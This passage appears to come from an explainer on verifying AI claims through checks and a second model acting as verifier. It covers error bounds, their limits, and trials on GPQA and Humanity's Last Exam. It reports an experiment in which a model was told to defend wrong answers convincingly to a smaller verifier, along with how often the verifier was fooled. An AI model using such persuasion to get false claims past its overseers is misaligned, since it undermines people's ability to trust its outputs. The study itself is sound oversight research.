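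The method works poorly when a false claim may fail only a few of the checks. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict passes 99% of these checks. With δ = 0.05 and c = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passes. Checking every requirement twice would be quicker, and would miss a single conflict only 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

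Several other conditions limit where the guarantee applies:

- The claim has to be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review. If the AI may submit a revised answer after each rejection, 20 false answers could together have up to a 20% chance of getting one accepted at δ = 0.01.
- The value of q has to come from the task. Questions that only clarify the AI's answer don't count as evidence. The verifier can follow up suspicious answers if they also make a random check with a fixed probability each round. If they do so half the time in the matrix example, q rises to 0.75 and they need 17 passes.
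- The value of c has to hold even if the AI's answers are accurate but hard to check. An average success rate for human checkers isn't enough.
- The limit on accepting false claims doesn't require honesty, but any guarantee that true claims get through requires the AI to answer adequately.

Zhang and colleagues say that such guarantees may not be possible for claims about how a program behaves on every input, and "this patch has no flaw" is usually a claim of that kind. The claim that a patch has a flaw can be easier to check, because a single input that makes the program misbehave proves it, no matter who supplied the input.

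### Trials with a language model as the verifier

Language models can have the same kind of conversation without a known q. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, answer a question and break its argument into three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, then accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest claim. The researchers counted an answer as trustworthy if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it. They assumed an honest prover and claimed no formal guarantee.

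They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Zhang and colleagues later reported how often the verifiers accepted initial answers that were right and ones that were wrong. Dividing these rates gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance:

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
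|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence on GPQA but not on Humanity's Last Exam. There, the answers it accepted were right 7.1 percentage points less often than the others, with a 95% interval from 13.9 points less often to 0.1 points more often. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They found that accepted answers were right 4.3 points more often than the others with Opus 4.6 as prover and Sonnet 4.6 as verifier, but the later paper omits this figure because the records don't show which answers had changed. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was 27.9 points.

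The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, the earlier paper reports that 84% of accepted answers were right, and the later one reports 94%. But the contrast between the two sets of questions is large, so a verifier model's record on manageable questions is weak evidence of how reliable its verdicts are on harder ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on GPQA. They gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because those mistakes were concentrated on hard questions, where Haiku was also more likely to be wrong. Neither rate can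 serve as q, because q would have to hold for every way of defending a false answer, and the researchers tried only two.
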